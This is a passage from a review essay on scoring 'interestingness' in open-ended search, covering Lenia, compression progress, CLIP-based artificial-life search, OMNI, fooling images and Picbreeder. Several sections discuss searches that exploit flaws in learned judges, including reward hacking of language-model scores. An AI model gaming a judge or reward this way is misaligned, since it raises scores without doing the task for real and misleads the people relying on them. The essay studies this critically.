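        put c in the cell
```

The first few candidates are random, since the map starts empty. After that, each candidate competes only with others that have similar features. A slow-moving pattern doesn't have to beat a fast one, so it can survive long enough to become the ancestor of something better. Competing locally helps against deception and also limits static, which may fill the cells for high complexity but can't displace anything elsewhere on the map.

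Scores such as compressed length, whose most interesting values lie somewhere in the middle, work better as an axis of the map. The search then keeps a candidate at every level from blank to static, and a person can look through them to see where the interesting ones are. At five seconds per candidate, viewing a 10-by-10 map takes about eight minutes.

The designer still has to choose the axes, the intervals and the quality score. If two patterns differ only in a feature that isn't one of the axes, they compete for the same cell, and the program discards one. The quality score has the same loopholes as before within each cell, so the search can return a hundred different flawed winners. Adding axes makes the map less likely to miss an important feature, but it multiplies the number of cells. With five intervals per axis, two axes give 25 cells and seven axes give 78,125.

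### Searching Lenia

Much of the recent work on diversity uses the cellular automaton Lenia, in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the program takes a weighted sum *u* of the cell's neighbourhood and changes the cell by a small multiple of

φ(*u*) = 2·e<sup>−(*u* − μ)²/2σ²</sup> − 1,

then cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The cell grows if *u* is close to μ and shrinks if it isn't, and σ sets how close is close enough. Under suitable settings, compact patterns form that hold together as they glide across the grid.

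Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, searched Flow-Lenia, a variant of Lenia in which total matter stays constant and each bit of matter carries its own rule settings, so that different "species" can share a grid. After some random runs, their program picks a random target in a space of measurements, finds the past simulation that came closest to it, mutates that simulation's settings and runs the result. The new simulation usually misses the target, but the program archives it, and it may be the closest starting point for a later target. The measurements included the size of the simulation's compressed video, the entropy of the matter at several scales, and how strongly kinds of matter spread through the population.

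The researchers divided each measurement into five intervals and counted how many of the resulting bins the program reached. It filled 576, compared with 205 for random settings. If the dimensions are the seven measurements they list, both figures are below 1% of the 78,125 bins, although many combinations are probably impossible. The comparison shows that the program is good at producing variety in the measurements it was aiming at. The evidence on whether the worlds are interesting is the researchers' own viewing of the videos. They saw clumps like bacterial colonies and large patterns that seemed to feed on small ones. They also thought that the most interesting worlds had a balance of several measurements rather than the highest value on any one. This impression, though informal, is a reason to use such measurements as axes rather than as targets to maximize.

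*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (Lorantos and Spector, 2025) combined three scores. A neural network first learned to summarise Lenia patterns as short lists of numbers. A pattern scored well if its summary stayed stable over time, was far from the population's average, and had few archived patterns near it. The program ranked each pattern by how many archived patterns were at least as good on all three scores and better on one. The stability score keeps out patterns that explode or fade away, which a search for difference alone would favour.

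They compared this with selection for stability alone, in 50 runs of 2,500 generations each. Both versions ran inside a quality-diversity program, so the comparison tests only what the extra scores add to that program.

| Average in the final collection | Stability alone | Three scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cell value ("mass") | 3.268 | 3.292 | +0.73% |
| Variety | 1.093 | 1.103 | +0.91% |
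| Compressed size | 3.861 | 3.820 | −1.06% |

The differences are statistically significant but very small. Each method produced up to 51,200 patterns, so significance is easy to achieve if the tests treated every pattern as a separate data point. Lorantos and Spector interpret the lower compressed size as a sign of more modular structure, but a higher one could as easily have been interpreted as a sign of greater richness. They describe the visible differences as subtle, based on their own judgment.

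In *The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026), the program also acts during the simulation. An agent called CARL sets itself a goal, then adds or removes a little activity near chosen cells at every step. Even a random patch placed beside a gliding pattern in Lenia may turn it, dissolve it, make it spread over the whole grid or change it into another stable pattern. Through trial and error, CARL learned to create stable patterns more often than simple hand-written strategies did, and to change the direction of existing ones. People could then give it directions and guide a pattern through a maze. These tasks test control, and a program can check whether they succeed. People steered the patterns but did not judge which ones were worth making.

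### Surprise and the noisy TV problem

A program can train a model to predict what it will see next and reward whatever the model gets wrong, instead of comparing descriptions. The usual unit of surprise is the bit. An event to which the model gave probability *p* has −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits of surprise, so a certain event has none and a fair coin toss has one. A designer doesn't have to list the features that matter, because the program stops rewarding anything the model already expects.

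But random input never stops earning a reward for surprise, because the model can't learn to predict it. Each new 64 by 64 frame of black-and-white static carries 4,096 bits of surprise, however long the model trains. An agent that explores a building in search of surprise will therefore stop at the first television tuned to a dead channel and stay there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. It arises because prediction error combines uncertainty that more learning would remove with uncertainty that no amount of learning can. Compressed length fails as a measure of interestingness on chaotic automata for much the same reason.

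### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed solution is to reward the improvement in the model instead of its error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, imagines an observer who stores everything seen so far and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Data is beautiful to this observer if it takes few bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. It is interesting while the number of bits is falling:

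*I*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) ∝ ∂*B*(*D*, *O*(*t*)) / ∂*t*,

where *D* is the data, *O*(*t*) is the observer's state at time *t*, and *B* is beauty. In discrete steps, if the observer needs *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*D*) bits at time *t*, the reward is the number of bits saved:

reward = *L*<sub>*t*−1</sub>(*D*) − *L*<sub>*t*</sub>(*D*).

Suppose an observer watches three signals, each 1,000 bits long, four times. The figures are illustrative.

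| Signal | Bits needed at each viewing | Total surprise | Bits saved after each viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Fresh random noise | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 4,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A pattern the observer can learn | 1,000, 600, 100, 100 | 1,800 | 400, 500, 0 |

A reward for surprise ranks the noise far above the other signals. A reward for bits saved is positive for the pattern and zero for the noise and the constant signal. It also disappears once the observer has learned the pattern, much as a person loses interest in a puzzle after solving it.

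The calculation has to include the size of the observer's model. Otherwise, a large network that memorised 1,000 random bits would be credited with saving 1,000 bits, even though the network now contains those bits and the total hasn't fallen. A real regularity takes fewer bits to store than it saves. Schmidhuber's example is Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that reduces the number of bits needed to record every falling apple.

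How well the score matches what people find interesting depends heavily on the choice of observer. An untrained network can make a lot of progress on a picture of plain stripes, which an adult takes in at a glance. An observer able to work out cellular automaton rules could make a lot of progress on chaotic pictures that look like noise to people. To match a person, the program would need something like the person's knowledge and limits. Schmidhuber also deliberately leaves out pleasure from other sources, such as a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. Such associations probably account for some of the evolved images that people choose. His examples from science, music and drawing make the theory plausible but don't establish how closely the score would follow a group of viewers' ratings.

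### Predicting where progress will come from

Compression progress is hard to use in a search because the program can score a candidate only after training a model on it, which would be very slow for 50,000 candidates. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore redefine interestingness as the progress an observer can still expect, and ask whether past progress predicts it.

They treat the observer's experience and the new object as one long string of bits. The observer describes the string in two parts, a model of its regularities and whatever the model leaves unexplained. Most increases in the model's size merely move bits from one part to the other. Occasionally a larger model captures a real regularity, and the total drops. Suppose the observer has considered models of up to *t* bits, and the last drop came at *m* bits. Then the probability of another drop is roughly

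2<sup>−(*t* − *m*)</sup>,

apart from a factor that depends on the length of the string and grows much more slowly. Ten more bits without progress make a further discovery about a thousand times less likely. In this theory the number and size of earlier drops hardly matter, although many existing programs choose what to study next by how large the latest improvement was.

The forecast also depends on how the strings are generated. The formula holds whether someone types the string itself at random or types a random program that outputs it, but strings produced by random programs have more hidden regularities. If the best description so far is 41 bits longer than the largest model considered, a further drop in its length is about 40 times as likely for these strings as for strings typed at random, and the expected saving is about 410 times as large. If slow programs are also less likely than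 fast ones, the theory predicts practically no further progress after any pause.

These results concern running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran small programs exhaustively. They used about 120 million programs for a simple string-rewriting system, 34 million starting rows for elementary cellular automaton rule 110, and 2.3 billion programs in the minimal programming language Brainfuck, with a limit of 100,000 steps each. For outputs that several programs produced, they recorded how much shorter the best program became as the time limit rose. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last improvement grew. The penalty on slow programs mattered less than in the theory.

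In an evolutionary search, this rule would favor spending further effort on the candidates that most recently yielded a discovery. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the rule is too pessimistic for objects with structure at many scales. They name the Game of Life as a likely example, where a long record of discoveries may be a good reason to expect more, but leave this as an open problem. Because they define interestingness by future compression, their experiments confirm that future compression is partly predictable, but not that people would agree with the definition.

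### How people explore

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026 compared such scores with what people do when nobody gives them a goal. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, let 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes. Players can gather wood, make tools, mine and fight monsters, but the researchers told them only how the controller worked. They measured how far each player got by counting achievements, such as making a pickaxe, which the game did not display. They then calculated three quantities from the record of play:

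- Entropy is −Σ *p*(*s*) log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the share of time spent in state *s*. A player who divides the time equally among eight states gets 3 bits.
- Information gain rewards rarely tried actions. After *N* tries of an action in a given state, the player has gathered log(1 + *N*). In bits, the first try adds 1 and the tenth adds 0.14.
- Empowerment measures control, as the largest amount of information a player's choice of action can carry about the next state. Four actions with four different, predictable results give 2 bits. If the result is random whatever the player does, the value is zero, so a noisy television offers no empowerment.

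Adults who scored higher on achievements also tended to have higher entropy, empowerment and information gain. Among the children, overall achievement correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, perhaps because a child can try many actions that do nothing. The finding for information gain is less certain than the others, because an earlier version of the study, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reported no significant link between information gain and achievement in either group.

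The evidence does not establish that people explore in order to maximise entropy or empowerment. The researchers defined a state partly by what the player was carrying, so a player who makes a new tool enters new states and gains an achievement at the same time. Playing for longer could also raise the totals for entropy, empowerment and achievements together. A stronger test would be to vary how much control or variety the game offers and see whether players' choices change in response.

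The comparison with artificial agents is more informative about how well the scores work as targets. The researchers rewarded one kind of agent for entropy and another for information gain, training each for a million steps. The adults, who took about 2,700 actions on average, explored further than both. The children covered more of the map than the information-gain agents but otherwise did about as well, and they did better than the entropy agents on most measures. The researchers trained no agent on empowerment because it requires too much computation.

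The entropy agents ended with less entropy than the other trained agents. The researchers suggest this happened because they calculated entropy from a short summary of what the player was facing and carrying, while the agents' reward used the full view, where a slightly different arrangement of trees counts as new. An agent can find that kind of novelty by wandering around, without making any tools.

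Over a session, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a reward for variety might work best early and a reward for control later. They also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often stated a goal, such as needing meat, reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is tiny, and stating goals may be a result of keen exploration rather than its cause.

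## Pretrained models as judges of interestingness

Novelty and entropy scores depend on a description a designer chose. A more recent proposal is to take the description, or the judgment of interestingness itself, from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on vast numbers of human-made pictures or texts. People photograph what interests them and write about what excites or bores them, so the model may have learned some of their sense of what deserves attention, even though nobody can write it down as a formula.

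A search can use a pretrained model to measure how similar two pictures are by comparing their embeddings, or it can prompt the model to judge whether something is interesting. Researchers have tried both approaches on simulated worlds and on tasks for learning agents. They have also used vision-language models to breed images and language models to rate theorems.

### Searching by embedding

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, use embeddings in a program called ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life). It relies mainly on CLIP, a vision-language model that learned from images and text on the internet to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. ASAL runs a simulation with settings θ, draws its state at step *T* as an image and passes the image to CLIP. Let *z*<sub>*T*</sub>(θ) be the resulting embedding, and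 let ⟨*a*, *b*⟩ be the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The program can pursue three objectives:

- Target: maximise the average over *T* of ⟨*z*<sub>*T*</sub>(θ), *p*<sub>*T*</sub>⟩, where *p*<sub>*T*</sub> is the embedding of a text prompt for that step.
- Open-endedness: minimise the average over *T* of max<sub>*T*′<*T*</sub> ⟨*z*<sub>*T*</sub>(θ), *z*<sub>*T*′</sub>(θ)⟩, the similarity of each frame to the most similar earlier frame.
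- Illumination: for a whole set of simulations, minimise the average of max<sub>θ′≠θ</sub> ⟨*z*<sub>*T*</sub>(θ), *z*<sub>*T*</sub>(θ′)⟩, the similarity of each simulation to its nearest neighbour in the set.

With the target objective, whoever writes the prompt decides what is interesting. In neural cellular automata, where the update rule is a small neural network, the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells" led to a rule under which a cell divides. In Particle Life, a simulation of coloured particles that attract or repel one another, a search for "a caterpillar" succeeded only with at least 1,000 particles. Kumar and colleagues usually attributed failed searches to the substrate's inability to produce the requested picture rather than to the search algorithm.

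The other two objectives are forms of novelty search that use CLIP's embedding to describe each simulation. For illumination, the program keeps 8,192 simulations. In each of 100,000 steps, it adds 32 mutated copies and removes the 32 simulations most like their neighbours. In Lenia, this produced many forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, a simulation of flocking birds, it rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle.

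The open-endedness objective applies the same idea within a single simulation. The similarities in this table are invented to show how it works.

| Simulation | Similarity of frames 2, 3 and 4 to the closest earlier frame | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen pattern | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New static in every frame | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two pictures that alternate | 0.80, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.93 |
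| A pattern that keeps changing its appearance | 0.80, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.82 |

The second row shows the advantage over older scores. A search that compares pixels keeps scoring static as new, but CLIP should give any two screens of static almost the same embedding because the same caption fits both.

None of these objectives uses CLIP to score directly how interesting a picture is. Kumar and colleagues argue that the embedding can stand in for a human observer, citing evidence that such models represent images much as people do. But people can find two pictures dull even when they agree that the pictures look different.

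### Ranking the Life-like automata

Kumar and colleagues tested the open-endedness score on cellular automata like the Game of Life, in which each cell is either alive or dead. A rule specifies a cell's next state for each combination of its current state and its number of live neighbours, from zero to eight. That makes 18 combinations and 2<sup>18</sup> = 262,144 rules, few enough to score them all. The team ran each rule for 2,048 steps from each of 256 random 64 by 64 grids, about 67 million runs, and compared 32 frames from each run.

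The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of the 262,144 rules. This is encouraging, but the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, so up to that many could rank above it. A ranking unrelated to interestingness would also put any given rule in the top 5% one time in 20. And if class 4 rules are as rare among these automata as Packard and Wolfram's random sample suggested, most of the top 5% are not class 4.

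Some of the highest-scoring rules may still deserve their rank. Those that Kumar and colleagues illustrate have moving patterns that neither die down nor fill the grid with chaos, and they lie close together when plotted by embedding. The Game of Life may also score lower because a small random grid often settles into still shapes and blinkers, after which each frame resembles the last. To find out whether the high scorers are more interesting, someone would have to show viewers rules from different parts of the ranking without revealing the scores.

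The choice of substrate also matters. Kumar and colleagues excluded Lenia and Boids from this search because early experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain there. They excluded neural cellular automata because they suspected that this substrate is too expressive and might not yield meaningful structure. A neural automaton that can produce almost any pattern could presumably keep changing its embedding without ever producing anything a viewer would find coherent. If so, the good results on Life-like automata are partly due to their simple rules, which leave a search little room to exploit CLIP's errors. *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) has since explored open-ended discovery in a variety of neural cellular automata.

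### CLIP, DINOv2 and raw pixels

To find out how much the foundation model contributes, Kumar and colleagues repeated the illumination of Lenia and Boids, replacing CLIP with either DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, or a simple pixel-based representation. They concluded that CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at producing "human-aligned" diversity, and that both were clearly better than pixels.

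They reached this conclusion by looking at the resulting collections, and they report no ratings from other people. The two models' advantage over pixels is believable, since pixel comparisons treat a pattern that has moved a short distance as a different pattern. The evidence that CLIP is slightly better than DINOv2 is much weaker. If the two are equally good, the benefit comes from general visual knowledge, and human-written image captions may add little.

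### A second model that writes the prompts

*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) extends ASAL so that a person writes only the first prompt. After each search, Gemma-3, a small vision-language model from Google, processes a video of the winning Lenia simulation and proposes the next target. It is instructed to propose something significantly different from the past that leads to "interesting lifelike behaviour". CLIP then guides the next search, which starts from the previous winner's settings.

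The experiments used nine starting prompts, including "a pepperoni pizza" and "a microbe", with eight rounds of 2,000 search steps each. In one version, each search aimed to match only the latest prompt, and in the other, the whole list so far. Simulations' scores were one minus the similarity between a frame and its closest earlier frame.

| | Latest prompt only | Whole list of prompts |
|---|---|---|
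| Average novelty score | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Average change from first round to last | +0.009 ± 0.004 | +0.002 ± 0.004 |
| Starting prompts for which the score rose | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

A score of 0.05 means that even the newest frames had a similarity of about 0.95 to something earlier in the run, so these are small changes. The last simulation in a run had been through eight times as many search steps as the first, which could account for some of the increase. CLIP supplied both the search score and the novelty score, and there were no human ratings to check either.

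With "a flower" as the starting prompt, Gemma-3 repeated "fragment" for the last four rounds. Some patterns faded out and, when the search had to match the whole list, never came back. Baid and colleagues suspect that seeing the earlier prompts biased Gemma-3 towards similar ones. A model can therefore follow an instruction to be bold for a round or two and still get stuck on similar ideas, much as an ordinary hill climber gets stuck on a local optimum.

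### OMNI

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, ask a language model for a verdict. Their aim is to train an agent that keeps acquiring new skills through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards for success. The agent needs a supply of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a standard way to find them is to measure learning progress:

LP = | *p*<sub>recent</sub> − *p*<sub>gradual</sub> |,

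where *p*<sub>recent</sub> is a running average of the agent's success rate on the task and *p*<sub>gradual</sub> is a smoother version that changes more slowly. (The program first adjusts both numbers to give more weight to tasks with low success rates.) Like compression progress, this measure ignores tasks the agent has mastered and tasks it cannot learn. But an agent can make progress indefinitely on trivial variations, such as laying out the same cutlery in slightly different positions.

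OMNI therefore adds a filter. It tells a language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The program multiplies the weight of every "boring" task by 0.001 and picks tasks with probability proportional to their weights. Suppose an agent is making equal progress on 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Sampling by learning progress alone would devote 14% of the training to the interesting tasks, while adding a correct filter would raise that share to 15/(15 + 0.09), or 99.4%.

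These task counts come from the main experiment, which used a version of Crafter without the survival elements. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. There were also 1,023 impossible tasks, on which the agent always failed. A second experiment used BabyAI, a grid world where agents follow written instructions, and a third used AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The kitchen had no fixed task list, so GPT-4 made up the tasks and wrote the code to check for success. The figures are medians of ten runs.

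| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting or boring (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen (no fixed total) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen. OMNI learned more of the boring tasks too, probably because an agent that can make a pickaxe has already learned most of what it needs to collect seven pieces of wood.

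The filter clearly helped the agents learn, but the experiments are weaker evidence that it captures human interest. In Crafter, Zhang and colleagues decided for themselves which tasks were interesting, and their prompt included examples of their choices. OMNI did almost as well as an "oracle" that applied a correct division of the tasks, so the language model could recover a distinction that most people would find obvious. It also handled boring tasks that were synonyms ("gather wood" for "collect wood") or combinations of other tasks. Nobody tested it on cases where people might hesitate or disagree.

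The kitchen comparison has a different weakness, because much of GPT-4's lead of 13 to 2 may come from suggesting tasks of suitable difficulty. The two baselines drew their tasks at random from sequences of up to ten conditions, and most were too hard. GPT-4 was asked for tasks that were both learnable and interesting, and some of its suggestions were as simple as picking up a knife.

### OMNI-EPIC

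Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let the language model invent the environment as well as the task. The loop runs as follows:

1. The program picks a task at random from an archive and retrieves the ones most like it, both solved and failed.
2. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be learnable and interesting.
3. A language model writes the Python code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success.
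4. A language model compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new.
5. An agent trains on the task. The program revises a failed task a limited number of times, then files it in the archive as solved or failed.

The agent was a simulated R2D2 robot that could move, turn and jump. Starting from three tasks, including crossing a bridge with gaps, the program invented ball games, deliveries between rooms and a task of clearing a building site with moving vehicles. In one short run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected one as uninteresting.

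Faldor and colleagues compared the full program with two controls, one without an archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. They measured variety by converting each task's description and code into a text embedding, reducing it to two dimensions and counting how many grid squares the tasks filled. The full program filled significantly more squares than either control. But with only three runs per method, an exact version of their test between two methods can't give a *p*-value below 0.05, so the result is borderline at best.

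Their other measure, ANNECS-OMNI, counts the tasks that a run creates, that the agent eventually solves, and that a foundation model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. The full program again did significantly better, over five runs per method, and its count kept rising for as long as they could keep running it. But the full program had already discarded tasks that a foundation model rated as uninteresting, while the control without this filter had kept them. The full program was therefore likely to score higher even if the model's ratings were unrelated to what people find interesting.

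In the paper's human study, 50 participants judged whether the robot had completed its tasks, and their answers matched the program's success test 72.7% of the time. They did not rate how interesting the tasks were.

### Whether a learned judge escapes Goodhart's law

Zhang and colleagues present their method as an answer to Goodhart's law. They point out that researchers have repeatedly written a formula for novelty or curiosity, optimised it and obtained results that satisfy the formula but miss its purpose. In their view, a foundation model avoids this because it has learned from human writing and needs no definition of interestingness.

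This is a good argument that a learned judge has fewer obvious loopholes. A blank image can't get a high rating by making a denominator close to zero, and the judge may recognise the seventh piece of wood as a repetition. But its ratings still contain errors, and selection favours candidates with large positive errors whether the score comes from zlib or a neural network. Training on human material can reduce the errors for familiar things, but it doesn't guarantee this for the unfamiliar candidates that a long search may produce.

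Zhang and colleagues accept this near the end of the same paper. They expect any model to reveal "pathologies" once it is optimized against. Training a task generator to score well with the judge, for example, could eventually make high scores an unreliable sign of interestingness. They propose to keep correcting the judge with new human ratings. This is reasonable, but it brings people back into the process, and it works only if they examine the high scorers often enough to notice the judge's mistakes.

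OMNI and OMNI-EPIC also test their judges far less severely than a long evolutionary run would. OMNI applies a yes-or-no filter to existing tasks, and no task changes in order to pass. In the short OMNI-EPIC run, 22 of the 23 tasks (96%) passed the final check, so the check hardly selected at all.

### Fooling images

An older experiment did apply that kind of pressure to a pretrained model. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved pictures to maximise an image classifier's confidence. Their main classifier was AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs to recognise 1,000 classes. They used MAP-Elites with one cell per class, so the program kept the picture AlexNet most confidently labelled a starfish, the one it most confidently labelled a baseball, and so on. They hoped the pictures would be recognisable.

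Most were not, at least to people who hadn't been told the label. The table gives the median confidence at the end of the runs, including runs with a second classifier trained on handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Picture stored as | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.6% |
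| Photographs | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.1% |

The last figure is close to the confidence the classifier gives real photographs. Even the runs that evolved each pixel separately, whose images look like television static, reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the photographic classes.

The CPPN pictures show features typical of their class but not the object. The "starfish" picture has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" picture has red stitching on white. Many of the pictures repeat one element throughout, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. The classifier had apparently learned to respond to parts and textures more than to the arrangement of a whole object.

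The explanation Nguyen and colleagues favour starts from what the classifier computes. For a picture *x* and a class *y*, its confidence is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*).

Suppose a certain picture has a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup> of turning up as a photograph of a starfish and 10<sup>−24</sup> of turning up as a photograph of anything else. The picture is extremely unlikely either way, yet the confidence in "starfish" is 99.99%, because confidence depends only on how the two probabilities compare. A model that also estimated *p*(*x*), the overall probability of the picture, could detect that it resembles no photograph at all, but such models did not yet work well enough on large images to test the idea.

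They did test some simpler defences. When they averaged the confidence of three different networks, evolution still produced images that fooled the group at 90% confidence or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes. They also retrained classifiers with an extra class for fooling images. Fifteen rounds of retraining did not help the digit classifier, but one round cut the photograph classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%.

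But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures, which the researchers had chosen for being recognisable, into the class for fooling images. It had learned to spot the style of CPPN images in general. As the judge of a CPPN search, it would mark down many of the pictures the search was supposed to find.

AlexNet is a very old model, so we can't apply these percentages to a current vision-language model. Nguyen and colleagues found that dogs and cats, which have many more classes and training images than other subjects, were the hardest to fake, and suggested that larger datasets might make fooling harder. The underlying problem is less specific to one model. CLIP also learned by discriminating, in its case between matching and mismatched captions, which doesn't require it to detect when a picture matches nothing well. A wrong interestingness rating is also harder to spot than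 a false "starfish" label, because anyone can see that the starfish is missing, while nothing visible in the picture contradicts the rating.

### The Innovation Engine

The same researchers used almost the same program to make art. *Innovation Engines* (2015) describes this version, which again combined CPPNs, MAP-Elites with 1,000 classes and a classifier's confidence as the fitness score. *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors* (2018) mentions strawberries, televisions and doughnuts among the objects that the pictures resembled, and notes that the same team had shown how easily such pictures fool a network.

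The researchers entered a selection of the pictures in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming. According to Lehman and colleagues' collection of stories about digital evolution, it was among the 35.5% of submissions that the jury accepted and the 21.3% that won an award. Museum visitors did not know that the pictures had evolved.

The two papers' results look contradictory mainly because they measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people could name the object without help, and people usually couldn't. But some of the same pictures look like their class once a viewer knows the label, and a picture can be attractive without looking like anything. The 1,000 cells also make the collection varied, since colours and textures that suggest a lizard don't suggest a bagel. The researchers then chose which pictures to submit. The award is evidence that the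 program can produce pictures people value, but it doesn't establish that a picture with 99% confidence is better than one with 60%.

In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune made it harder for an object to score well by accident. They evolved solid objects, rendered each one from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidence scores together. An object that scores 0.9 from every angle gets 0.53. One that scores 0.99 from five angles and 0.01 from the sixth gets less than 0.01, so an object that fools the network from only some angles scores close to zero. In a user study, they found a link between the network's confidence and people's ability to recognise the objects.

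They also let the background colour evolve, because the network might recognise a fish only against blue. That helps the search, but the blue raises the network's confidence without any improvement in the shape. Recognisability is also a limited proxy for interestingness. A perfect rendering of an ordinary banana would get the highest possible score in its class, and the score would never favour something stranger, however many bananas the program had already made.

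In all these versions of the engine, the classifier determines both a picture's cell and its quality, so a single mistake can put a picture in the wrong cell and make it the champion there. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), which applies MAP-Elites to sound, separates these two functions.

### A language model as judge of stories

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) comes closer to testing a modern judge under evolutionary pressure. It uses MAP-Elites to evolve short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician. One language model writes variations on texts from the archive. Another rates where each story falls, for example between romance and horror, and is asked whether it is a good story on the requested subject. The fitness score is based on the log probability that this second model gives to "yes" rather than "no".

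The search ran for 2,000 iterations, and people then rated some of the winning texts. Their ratings agreed reasonably well with the language model's, and they judged the texts better and more varied than those from simpler methods. This is stronger evidence than there is for ASAL or OMNI, because people rated texts that the model had already selected.

The same study found that equal steps in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in what a reader would notice, so the researchers had to space the cells of the map unevenly. They also found that scores based on a pretrained model's embeddings were more prone to reward hacking than scores from asking a language model directly. In reward hacking, a search raises its score without improving the result. That finding concerns text, but it is a reason to be cautious about ASAL, which relies entirely on embeddings. An appendix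 comparing human ratings with the model's scores reports signs of reward hacking with direct questions too.

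## People, target images and vision-language models as selectors in Picbreeder

Picbreeder lets us compare selectors while most of the search stays the same. Visitors to the website chose which CPPN images to breed from. Researchers later replaced the visitors, first with a formula that measured resemblance to a target image and then with vision-language models. All three versions evolved CPPNs with the NEAT algorithm, so large differences between their results probably come from the selector.

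### Breeding, publishing and branching

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a site where, at each step, a visitor picked between one and 14 parents from a screen of 15 images. Other visitors could branch a published image by starting a new session from a copy of its network, which left the original unchanged on the site.

The Living Image Project, an earlier website, instead combined its visitors' preferences by vote and needed 300 votes for each new generation. It completed 25 generations in 14 months, and visitors who wanted different things had no way to coordinate.

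By August 2010, Picbreeder's visitors had made more than 155,000 selections and published over 7,500 images, 88% of which were branched from other images. The session that produced a published image lasted 20 generations on average, with a median of 11. Including its ancestors, the average image took 151 generations to breed, far more than most people would sit through.

Secretan and colleagues also bred some networks by random selection for similar numbers of generations. The pictures had more structure than random pixels but didn't resemble anything familiar. The sample they show is small, but it suggests that users' choices are a major reason the site has so many faces and fish.

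Visitors could also rate published images. The average rating correlated only weakly with the number of generations behind an image (0.09) and with the number of nodes (0.12) and connections (0.11) in its network. Scoring images by network size would therefore have been a poor substitute for visitors' ratings. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, since the average image received only 1.4 ratings.

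### Stepping stones

The site's best-known image is the Skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors look like a crescent, a donut and a dish, and nothing about them suggests a skull. The users who selected them liked them for their own sake.

Such ancestors are called stepping stones. They make a later design reachable, whether or not they resemble it. A descendant inherits structure in the network, such as left-right symmetry, which later mutations can turn into something else.

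The ratings show a similar pattern. Secretan and colleagues counted 763 top-rated images, defined as those with at least three ratings and an average of 3 or more. These had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for images in general, so top-rated images tended to be better parents. But only about 280 of the 763 had top-rated parents. The rest came from parents outside the top-rated group or from random starting networks, so a search that bred only from top-rated images would have missed most of them.

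### Published images as targets

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, gave Picbreeder's own software the task of evolving six published greyscale images again. A formula replaced the user. It compared the brightness of every pixel in a 128 by 128 image, and the differences between adjacent pixels, with the same features of the target. For a feature with value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the mismatch is

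*d* = 1 − e<sup>−5|*c* − *t*|</sup>,

and the candidate's score is

fitness = 1 − (average *d*)².

A perfect copy scores 1. A feature off by 0.1 has a mismatch of 0.39, and one off by 0.5 has a mismatch of 0.92, so large and very large errors get almost the same mismatch.

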